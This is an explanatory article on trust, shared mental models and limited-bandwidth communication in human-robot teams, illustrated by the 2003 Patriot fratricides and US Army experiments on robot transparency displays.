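# Trust and mutual mental models in human–robot teams with limited communication

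## What trust, mental models and bandwidth mean in a human–robot team

A human–robot team is a group in which people and robots share a task and each depends on what the other does. Armies and rescue services use robots to search buildings, scout ahead and deal with bombs. For most of these robots' history, a person steered them from a distance. As robots take over more of the steering and some of the deciding, the person's work shifts towards judging when to act on a robot's report, when to check it and when to step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, describe that judgement in terms of trust and mental models. Both depend on communication, which is often poor during operations. The radio link may be degraded (slow, delayed, intermittent or jammed), and the person holding the handset may have only a few seconds to use it.

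Suppose an infantry squad has sent a small tracked robot into a three-storey building, and it has gone round a corner, out of sight. About once a minute, a line of text appears on the squad leader's handset: "Second floor, three rooms searched, no persons found, battery 61 per cent, moving to stairs." The squad leader must decide whether to bring the squad in behind the robot, but cannot learn from that line how the robot searched the rooms, or whether the third door was even open.

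### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Both conditions hold in the building, because the squad leader can't see into the rooms and an occupied building is more dangerous than an empty one.

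Reliance is what the person then does, whether that is accepting the report, checking it, overriding the robot or ignoring it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes rely on machines they don't trust much. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) observe in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* that a soldier might always choose to send the robot to a bomb because of the danger, however confident the soldier is about disarming it by hand. How often soldiers use a robot is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust it.

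Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. It can be too high or too low. A squad that trusts its robot too much walks into an occupied room because the robot reported "no persons found". A squad that trusts the robot too little searches every room again and exposes people to the danger the robot was meant to spare them. Lee and See give real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Training that only raised confidence in the automation would have helped in the mills but made matters worse on the ship, which is why Ososky and colleagues want appropriate rather than maximum trust.

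A single overall level of trust is too coarse for the squad leader, who may have good reason to believe the robot about its battery and little reason to believe it about people. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that follows such differences between functions, and "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes from moment to moment, as when smoke fills the corridor and the camera loses range. Trust has poor resolution if it barely changes while the machine's ability varies widely, even if the average level of trust is about right.

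### Mental models, shared and mutual

Whether the squad leader should believe the line depends on what "searched" means when this robot reports it. If the robot looks for people with a heat-sensing camera, it will miss a man standing behind a glass partition, because ordinary window glass blocks the radiation the camera detects. A soldier who knows this takes "no persons found" to mean that the robot found no warm bodies in the open. That knowledge is part of a mental model, the working picture of a teammate or system that a person uses to explain what it has done and predict what it will do next.

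The idea that teams share such models comes from research on expert human crews. In *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) divided the knowledge a team needs into four models. The first covers the equipment and its limits, and the second covers the task and its contingencies. The team interaction model covers who does what and who talks to whom, and the team model covers what each member knows and is good at. Members who share these models can anticipate one another and adjust without discussion, which matters most when they cannot talk.

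Mathieu and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, tested whether similar mental models go with better teamwork and performance in 56 pairs of undergraduates flying simulated combat missions on a personal computer. Each student separately compared concepts two at a time, and an algorithm scored how closely partners' answers agreed. Pairs with more similar models of the task or the team worked together better afterwards and performed better, and the better teamwork fully accounted for the link between similarity and performance. The experimenters measured similarity but did not manipulate it, so the result shows only an association, among students in a simulation.

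Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, cite the psychologist Nancy Cooke's argument that efficient teamwork depends more on effective interaction than on extensive common knowledge. If shared knowledge matters more, a well-trained squad that loses contact can keep working from what it already knows, whereas if interaction matters more, the loss of contact itself harms the teamwork. The flight-simulator result fits either view, since the shared models helped only through what the pairs did together.

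Soldiers can leave most of their models of one another unspoken because they have the same senses and training, and recognise each other's mistakes from their own experience. A robot has none of this in common with them. Barnes and colleagues call the human team only a metaphor for people working with software agents. An agent represents the world with formal rules, probabilities or optimisation routines, which are exact within narrow limits. People reason more flexibly, using rules of thumb, emotion and imagery, and make different kinds of errors. Ososky and colleagues add that a robot is both equipment and a team member, so a soldier needs a model of its hardware and a model of it as a colleague.

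The errors differ in pattern as well as in number. People are unreliable in detail but notice and correct many of their own slips. Ososky and colleagues cite a 2005 review of military and rescue ground robots, which found 6 to 20 hours between failures, with causes that included stuck tracks, dead sensors and lost communications. Those robots are old now, but the same paper cites an experiment with a more lasting finding about people. When a diagnostic aid dropped from 100 to 80 per cent reliability partway through, its users gave it a lower reliability rating than people who had used an 80 per cent aid from the start gave theirs. The users had no explanation for the drop, and without one they overcorrected.

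People who lack a mental model of a robot base one on its outward features. In another experiment, participants expected a Chinese-speaking robot to know more about Chinese landmarks than an English-speaking one. This inference is sensible for a person but poor for a robot, because the language a robot speaks may have nothing to do with the information in its database.

The robot also needs a model of the person. Mutual mental models are the person's model of the robot and the robot's model of the person, including each one's limits. The robot's model is a set of stored data and rules for predicting what the person will do, what they need and what they can take in. Some designs include a numerical estimate of the person's trust. Barnes and colleagues illustrate the need for such a model with the command to put a glass of water down. A human helper looks for a table, but a machine that processes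 only the words might drop the glass or set it on the floor.

The machine's model of its human teammate is often missing. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper on office and scientific work, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) note that efforts to explain AI systems tend to teach the person about the system, while the system keeps no model of the person. Fluent language does not solve this problem. They cite a 2024 comparison in which language models, when writing turns of dialogue, checked and acknowledged understanding less often than people do. This evidence does not come from combat, but a squad has less time than an office team to discover a misunderstanding.

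### What a machine needs in order to work as a team player

"Be a good teammate" is too vague for engineers to use as a specification. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) reduces it to three requirements, drawing in part on an earlier list of ten challenges for making automation a team player. Each requirement applies to both the person and the machine.

- **Observability** means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task and surroundings, visible to the other, and can interpret the other's signals. The squad leader needs to learn that the third door was shut. The robot needs some sign that the squad has moved.
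- **Predictability** means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. If the robot always waits at a stairwell for permission, the squad can count on finding it there.
- **Directability** means that each can influence what the other does, by an order or by something milder such as a warning. The squad leader can send the robot back to the shut door, and the robot can alert the squad to a weak floor.

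Johnson and colleagues discuss a field study that shows what happens without them. A team of scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. When something went wrong, they could not see the robot carrying out its commands, so they lacked the context to tell one possible cause from another. They had trouble working out why the robot had made certain decisions. Only the robot could perform some actions, and the scientists had no way to exert authority over it. The squad is in a similar position, but also faces an enemy.

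Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so they aim for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the work at hand. The same caution applies to transparency, the broader term for how far a machine lets people see what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. US Army researchers have divided transparency into levels. The information a machine shares must fit within both what the radio can carry and what a person can take in, and these limits are quite different.

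### Two bottlenecks

Bandwidth is the amount of information that a channel carries per second. On a radio link of 10 kilobits (10,000 bits) per second, a status message of 100 bytes, or 800 bits, takes 800 ÷ 10,000 = 0.08 seconds to send. An image of 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, takes 80 seconds, and a robot moving at one metre per second will have travelled 80 metres by the time the whole image arrives. These sending times ignore the extra data that radio protocols add and the resending of messages corrupted by interference. Telephone systems compress speech to between 4.75 and 23.85 kilobits per second, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), so the link could carry at most one compressed voice, or two at the lowest rate.

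Human limits are harder to state because they depend on what counts as information. A study of 17 languages found that speech carries about 39 bits per second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* reports that a syllable carries 5 to 8 bits, depending on the language, and that multiplying this by syllables per second gives nearly the same rate in every language. But listeners can guess much of what is coming. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to account for the preceding words and found an average of about 13 bits per second in English conversation, with wide variation from moment to moment.

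Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. For example, an expert typist strikes ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Memory champions and professional video-game players reach similar rates. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) stresses, the measure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so it includes which key a typist presses but not how hard. Xie and Alanwar consider the estimates in this area accurate to about an order of magnitude.

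The radio's 10,000 bits per second can't be compared directly with the soldier's 10, because the radio's bits include all the redundancy that the human figure leaves out. Comparing times is fairer. The status message's 100 characters make roughly 20 words, which take about five seconds to read at the 238 words per minute that Xie and Alanwar give for adults reading non-fiction. The link could deliver some sixty more such messages in that time, so the soldier is the bottleneck for text. The radio is the bottleneck for pictures, since the link needs 80 seconds to deliver the image and people can recognise an object in about half a second. Five seconds of reading is a long time for someone who is also watching a doorway, and a better radio will not help a squad leader who already has more messages than time to read them.

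### Relying on a model without the means to correct it

The less the two sides can send each other, the more each must rely on its model of the other, and the fewer chances it has to find out that the model is wrong. The squad leader who has never heard about the glass partition assumes "searched" means what it would mean coming from a human scout. A single picture might show the partition, which the status line never does. Each uneventful status line then makes the leader's mistaken model seem more accurate.

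Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop that can reinforce itself even when communication is good. People tend not to use a machine they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and their trust has no chance to grow. They may monitor a machine less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep rising despite occasional faults. A small difference in first impressions may therefore lead one operator to hand over everything and another to do everything by hand. How easily a person can break out of the loop depends on the kind of automation. A soldier can check a device that highlights possible targets against the scene itself, without acting on its cues. But an operator can judge a pump controller only while it is running the pump. The robot in the building is more like the pump controller, because the squad has to send it in to learn how well it searches, and even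 then sees only a line of text.

Delay and silence make the correction even harder. According to Lee and See, reliance becomes unstable when trust lags behind a machine's current ability, and late messages add to that lag. If no message comes, the robot may be stuck, out of power, jammed or have nothing to report. The squad leader can rely only on a mental model of the robot to judge which it is, when there is least evidence to test that model.

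Some of the correction can happen before the mission, when bandwidth is not an issue. *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) cites an experiment in which people who received explanations for an automated aid's errors trusted it more appropriately, while people without explanations sometimes distrusted even a reliable aid. Ososky and colleagues report that a warning about a robot's limitations reduced the effect of its later mistakes. A briefing could cover the glass, but not a sensor that fails on the second floor, because shared understanding goes out of date during the work. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which collaborators build a shared understanding, act on it, and have to rebuild it when their understanding diverges. In the building, the team has to do this over the same 10-kilobit link, and someone in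 the squad must have the five seconds needed to read the message.

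## The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003

The squad leader and the tracked robot are invented, but a US Army crew in Kuwait faced a similar decision in March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq. The crew had very little time and a poor connection to anyone who might have corrected them. They acted on a machine's report about something they could not see, and killed two British airmen.

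Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky by radar and destroys them with missiles. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which soldiers direct the firing. The computer sorts each track, the record of one moving object, into a category such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on a radar's transmissions). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance after 2003.

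### The engagement

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Tornado was the second of two jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 02:48 local time on 23 March (23:48 GMT on 22 March), it had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles.

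The battery's radar picked up the jet, and the computer compared its flight with the profile of an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. A symbol on the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification query and received no reply. The track now met every condition for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to shoot at one in self-defence. They fired an interceptor, which killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

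The RAF inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, gives three minutes from the classification to the loss of the aircraft, which fits the British figure if the query and the interceptor's flight took up the rest. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds for the decision. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.) The difference matters because the inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had held their fire while the Tornado changed its flight path. A crew with a minute could have used part of it to wait, but waiting would hardly have helped if they had less than ten seconds.

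Training made the crew more likely to fire, because it taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That doctrine makes sense against a real anti-radiation missile, which would destroy the radar of a crew that hesitated. But crews had practised recognising generic threats rather than the particular threats from Iraq or the system's own false alarms. The crew had followed the rules, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

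### Why the Tornado did not answer

The query was part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ground or in another aircraft sends a coded radio signal, and the receiving aircraft's transponder replies automatically. IFF has five modes, which can work together or separately. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes a friendly reply much harder to fake.

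A correct reply identifies a friend, but a target that does not reply could be either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Even a working transponder may fail to answer. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on a briefing in which the Army's lessons-learned centre noted that aircraft transponders had jammed in earlier tests and exercises because they received so many queries.

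On the night of the shoot-down, the battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's Mode 4 had passed a check before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had logged no fault. The navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the RAF inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded at any point in the mission. The most likely cause was a failed power supply, and some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew could use the procedures for flying home without IFF only if they knew that theirs had failed.

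The inquiry concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely. This is hard to reconcile with its best explanation for why the Tornado did not reply, which was a failed power supply. If that supply fed the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The codes would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4.

### The missing communications equipment

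The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, which had its own voice and data links. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, regardless of its computer's mode.

Without the data link, the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace that other units shared. The inquiry thought that with a better picture, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It also thought the lack of a direct connection might have made it harder for the battery to get the Mode 1 codes.

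The crew needed very little information. A message such as "Two Tornados inbound to Ali Al Salem, one not answering IFF" would take a fraction of a second to send over the 10-kilobit link in the earlier example. But somebody at headquarters had to know that the battery needed it. Otherwise the crew had to think of asking, send the question to headquarters through the neighbouring battery, and get an answer before they had to decide. Different return procedures could have reduced the need for any message. The inquiry noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the people who wrote the procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and how far their missiles reached.

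The communication problem went beyond the battery's incomplete set of radios. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that even the links between major air-defence systems were too poor to give everyone the same picture. The board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. The Army's lessons-learned centre also called communications a "choke point" and urged commanders not to leave batteries operating on their own.

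### What the crew did not know

The crew's mental model of Patriot had serious gaps, and other people in the Army and the Pentagon could have filled several of them.

- Patriot's computer had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Hawley found that developers had not fully corrected the problem and that information about it never reached operator training or procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.
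- Patriot units had aimed at friendly aircraft in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, with simulated missiles, as CBS News reported. A 1996 Pentagon report had already described "very high" levels of fratricide, the military term for an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake.
- Friendly aircraft had also appeared as incoming missiles on the screens of a Patriot unit in Jordan in the months before the war. According to CBS-11 News (2004), nobody alerted the operators or aircrews in Iraq.
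- The label on the Tornado's track was likely to change within a short time. Crews who had not practised with false alarms had little reason to expect this.

The Patriot's crew had no way to know that the Tornado's transponder was dead. They had only the computer's label for the aircraft, which was based on its flight path and an unanswered IFF query. The Tornado's crew did not know about the failure either, so nobody had the information that would have prevented the shot. To reveal such failures, the commander of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure.

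### Two more incidents

On 24 March an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported Central Command's statement that the battery's radar had locked on to the jet, and that the pilot's anti-radiation missile damaged the radar but hurt no one. According to Government Executive, the Patriot crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and the system had identified the F-16 as hostile. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy missile site. The pilot faced the reverse of the Patriot crew's problem, having to interpret a radar signal with no quick way to ask who was operating the radar.

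On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards the battery. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident" that the others were right, and the command centre ordered two launches.

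Hawley describes the event differently. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units had put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

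The two accounts disagree on whether Patriot misread the jet or a phantom track near it, and on whether the command centre meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the standby rule added control but also created a new danger. Under the rule, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to shoot, and the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

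The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, the combined air-defence system gave its units too little situational awareness, which is an understanding of what is around them and what it is likely to do next. Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not reliably exchange their tracks or match them with one another. Third, Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the war. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but the crews in Iraq faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

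In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, which the board describes as a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

An illustrative calculation shows why the ratio matters. Suppose that Patriot wrongly labels a friendly aircraft as a missile on one sortie in 10,000 and never misses a real missile. The error rate is invented, but the other numbers are the board's:

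- False missile tracks: 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1
- Real missile tracks: 9
- Share of alarms that are false: 4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) = 31 per cent

Nearly a third of the alarms would be wrong, even though the computer would have labelled 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. An operator who had seen it label passing aircraft correctly for days would have reason to think it very accurate. But when an alarm sounds, the operator needs to know what share of alarms are true, which depends on how many missiles the enemy launches. With the same error rate and 900 enemy missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false, and firing without hesitation would usually be right.

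The same arithmetic applies to an unanswered IFF query. If one friendly flight in a hundred failed to reply (another invented figure), there would have been 410 silent friendly flights during the war, compared with nine missiles. Silence would then be weak evidence of a missile without the flight path, and the criteria for judging the flight path were too broad.

The record was also poor. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which nine hit missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were fratricides. Ten of the 11 targets were labelled "ballistic missile", and nine of those labels were right. The only target labelled as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to give an error rate, but it shows why a good record against ballistic missiles was no reason to trust the label on the Tornado. Operators whose trust had what Lee and See call functional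 specificity, meaning that it differed from one function to another, would have judged the two kinds of label separately.

Central Command's account of the F/A-18 also shows why agreement between batteries can be weak evidence. The batteries had the same type of radar and classified tracks in a similar way, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other. Much of the operators' growing confidence may have come from counting the same error twice. If two batteries each made an error on one flight in 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same flight only once in 100 million, and their agreement would be close to proof.

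### Hawley on training and monitoring

Hawley traces the problem to a decision about the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its firing logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that defended against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once an operator gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. This was reasonable in a nuclear war, when there would be little else in that part of the sky and commanders would accept very high risks. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Its automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence a decision. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

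That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to control each step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with Patriot after the war and began to rely on the automatic mode. It then trained Patriot crews less and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. According to the Army's lessons-learned centre, training concentrated on ballistic missiles for the next 12 years, and some of the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft weakened.

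After the 2003 incidents, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are bad at watching an automatic system for long periods when almost nothing happens. They become less familiar with the situation and with the controls, so they notice a fault late and take longer to regain control. Hawley considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

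Patriot's training did little to prepare crews for that one minute. The Army's inquiry criticised its "rote drills", which left out high-level judgement. Crews became good at set procedures and took this as proof that they were ready for combat. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one, because it approves whatever the system recommends. But he puts most of the responsibility on earlier decisions by designers, who automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators without testing whether people could do it. *Not by widgets alone*, his article in the Armed Forces Journal (2011), calls this "undisciplined automation". *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents, also uses the Patriot fratricides as a case.

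Hawley is not neutral, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a paper he wrote in 1992, and the incidents proved him right. His team worked from documents, interviews and observation of crews, which cannot show how much each cause contributed. But the RAF inquiry, the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board all reached similar conclusions about training. Poor vigilance is a weaker explanation for the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew noticed the alarm, sent a query and acted in time, but wrongly believed the label.

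### Losing trust and restoring control

Pilots were among the first to lose trust in Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews whose stress rose whenever they flew within Patriot's range. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some released chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot, said the military should have stopped using the system until it understood the shoot-downs.

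After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the fight. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre calls this loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shoot-downs. That is a strong claim, since Hawley notes that no more ballistic missiles came during the campaign. But because nobody could tell when Patriot's labels were reliable, the order removed its protection against ballistic missiles, which it had handled well.

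The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on. The Army added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement but does not put the launchers on standby. Instructors began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) also lists satellite radio for battalion command posts and software that better identified and matched tracks.

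Requiring the Patriot crew's consent to fire would probably not have saved the Tornado by itself, because on the RAF inquiry's account the decision was already theirs. They fired because the label, the silence and their training all favoured firing. More control helps only when operators have information or skill that the computer lacks. Later evidence on this is mixed. Fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent in a 2006 operational test of new Patriot software, and Hawley's team found that the test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance. A trial of training designed to build expertise went well, but the Army did little to adopt it.

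Systems under closer human control also shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives many reasons, some of them systemic. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, as CENTCOM confirmed in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The suspected shooter was a piloted fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*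 (2026).

More operator control also slows the response, which matters most under heavy attack. Hawley criticizes the automatic mode but accepts that it is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators who trust the system too little in that situation and insist on checking every shot can be overwhelmed. In a hypothetical attack of 20 missiles within a minute, a crew that needs ten seconds to approve each engagement can approve only six. Crews also cannot simply choose a mode to suit the threat, because the Defense Science Board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time. A crew would then have to let the computer fire freely at some tracks and check its decisions on others, using the same labels that had failed in 2003.

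## US Army experiments on what a robot should tell a soldier

The symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed what the computer had concluded about the Tornado, but not how broad the criteria were or how soon the label might change. Such details might help a soldier or only add to their reading. The US Army Research Laboratory began a series of experiments on this question in 2014. Most of them used the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), a simulated small ground robot that moves with an infantry squad and shows its state on a soldier's display. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the project. *Squad-Level Soldier-Robot Dynamics* (Swiecicki, Elliott and Wooldridge, 2015) describes related Army work that used structured interviews to explore what an intelligent robot could do in a squad.

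### Three levels of transparency

The display is based on a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these steps into three levels of information that a machine should give about itself.

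Level 1 covers what the robot is doing, including its current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers why it proposes that action, including constraints such as low fuel or impassable ground, and any gaps in its information. For example, if the ASM has to cross an area without data on where it could shelter from enemy fire, it should notify the soldier. Level 3 covers what the robot predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are. In Endsley's account, each step depends on the one before, but a display can leave a level out. Chen and colleagues suggest that a soldier who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

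In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) imagine a soldier on patrol whose display shows that mortars have recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge protects another path. The table contains invented messages that put a similar report into words, with reading times that assume the 238 words per minute used earlier.

| Level | Message | Characters | Words | Reading time |
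|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Moving to north gate by east track. Battery 61 per cent." | 56 | 11 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | "West track is shorter but under mortar fire. Rock ledge shields east track." | 75 | 13 | 3 seconds |
| 3 | "Should reach gate in 12 minutes with battery at 48 per cent. Unsure of ground beyond ledge: no image since yesterday." | 117 | 21 | 5 seconds |
| All three | | 250, with spaces between messages | 45 | 11 seconds |

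A 10-kilobit link could send all three messages in 0.2 seconds. Reading them takes longer, and the full report takes about four times as long to read as the first line. Leaving out the reasons saves the reader only three seconds, because the prediction and its uncertainty take up the most words.

The ASM's designers therefore used pictures. Barnes and colleagues describe a map of the route with icons for timing, the main reason behind the route, and uncertainty. The map showed less information than the displays the military was developing for planning missions, because an infantry squad has to react at once. A soldier can take in an icon faster than a sentence, but only after learning what it means. A fixed set of icons can also show only the reasons its designers thought of.

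Uncertainty is the hardest part to show. In research that Chen and colleagues reviewed, people misjudged very high and very low probabilities. For example, a rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, although it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues suggest showing ranges or graphics instead of single numbers, but found no clear evidence that any one method is best.

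The researchers expected more transparency to help people match their trust to the robot's reliability, but not always to raise that trust. An experiment can test this only if the robot is sometimes wrong.

### Testing the display

Boyce and colleagues tested three versions of the display on 45 college students, 15 per version. The students watched a vehicle icon follow a set route across a map in six scenarios and answered questions about it along the way. In the basic version, a status icon showed the condition of the robot's perception, battery, mechanical parts and communications in green, yellow or red. The second version added coloured zones for shelling, radio conditions and terrain, which explained why the robot's condition changed. The third added a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route and used opacity to mark uncertain zones.

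Trust changed little. On a scale of 11 questions, each scored from 1 to 7, the average total fell from 54.6 to 52.7 with the basic version, rose from 57.2 to 60.7 with the second and fell from 61.5 to 60.1 with the third. Overall, these changes differed by a barely statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), and no two groups differed significantly from each other. Another trust questionnaire showed no effect.

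The extra information did not clearly improve situation awareness either. On four questions that students could answer with any version, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent. When asked why the robot had lost resources, students with the second version scored 86 per cent and those with the basic version scored 31 per cent, but the basic version did not show the hazard zones, which students needed to see to answer.

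Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as displays gave people more to read. On NASA's standard workload questionnaire, the groups averaged 38, 37 and 41 out of 100, and the differences were not significant. This is weak evidence that the extra information did not add to workload, because with 15 students per group and such varied scores, two groups would have had to differ by about 12 points to reach significance in a simple comparison.

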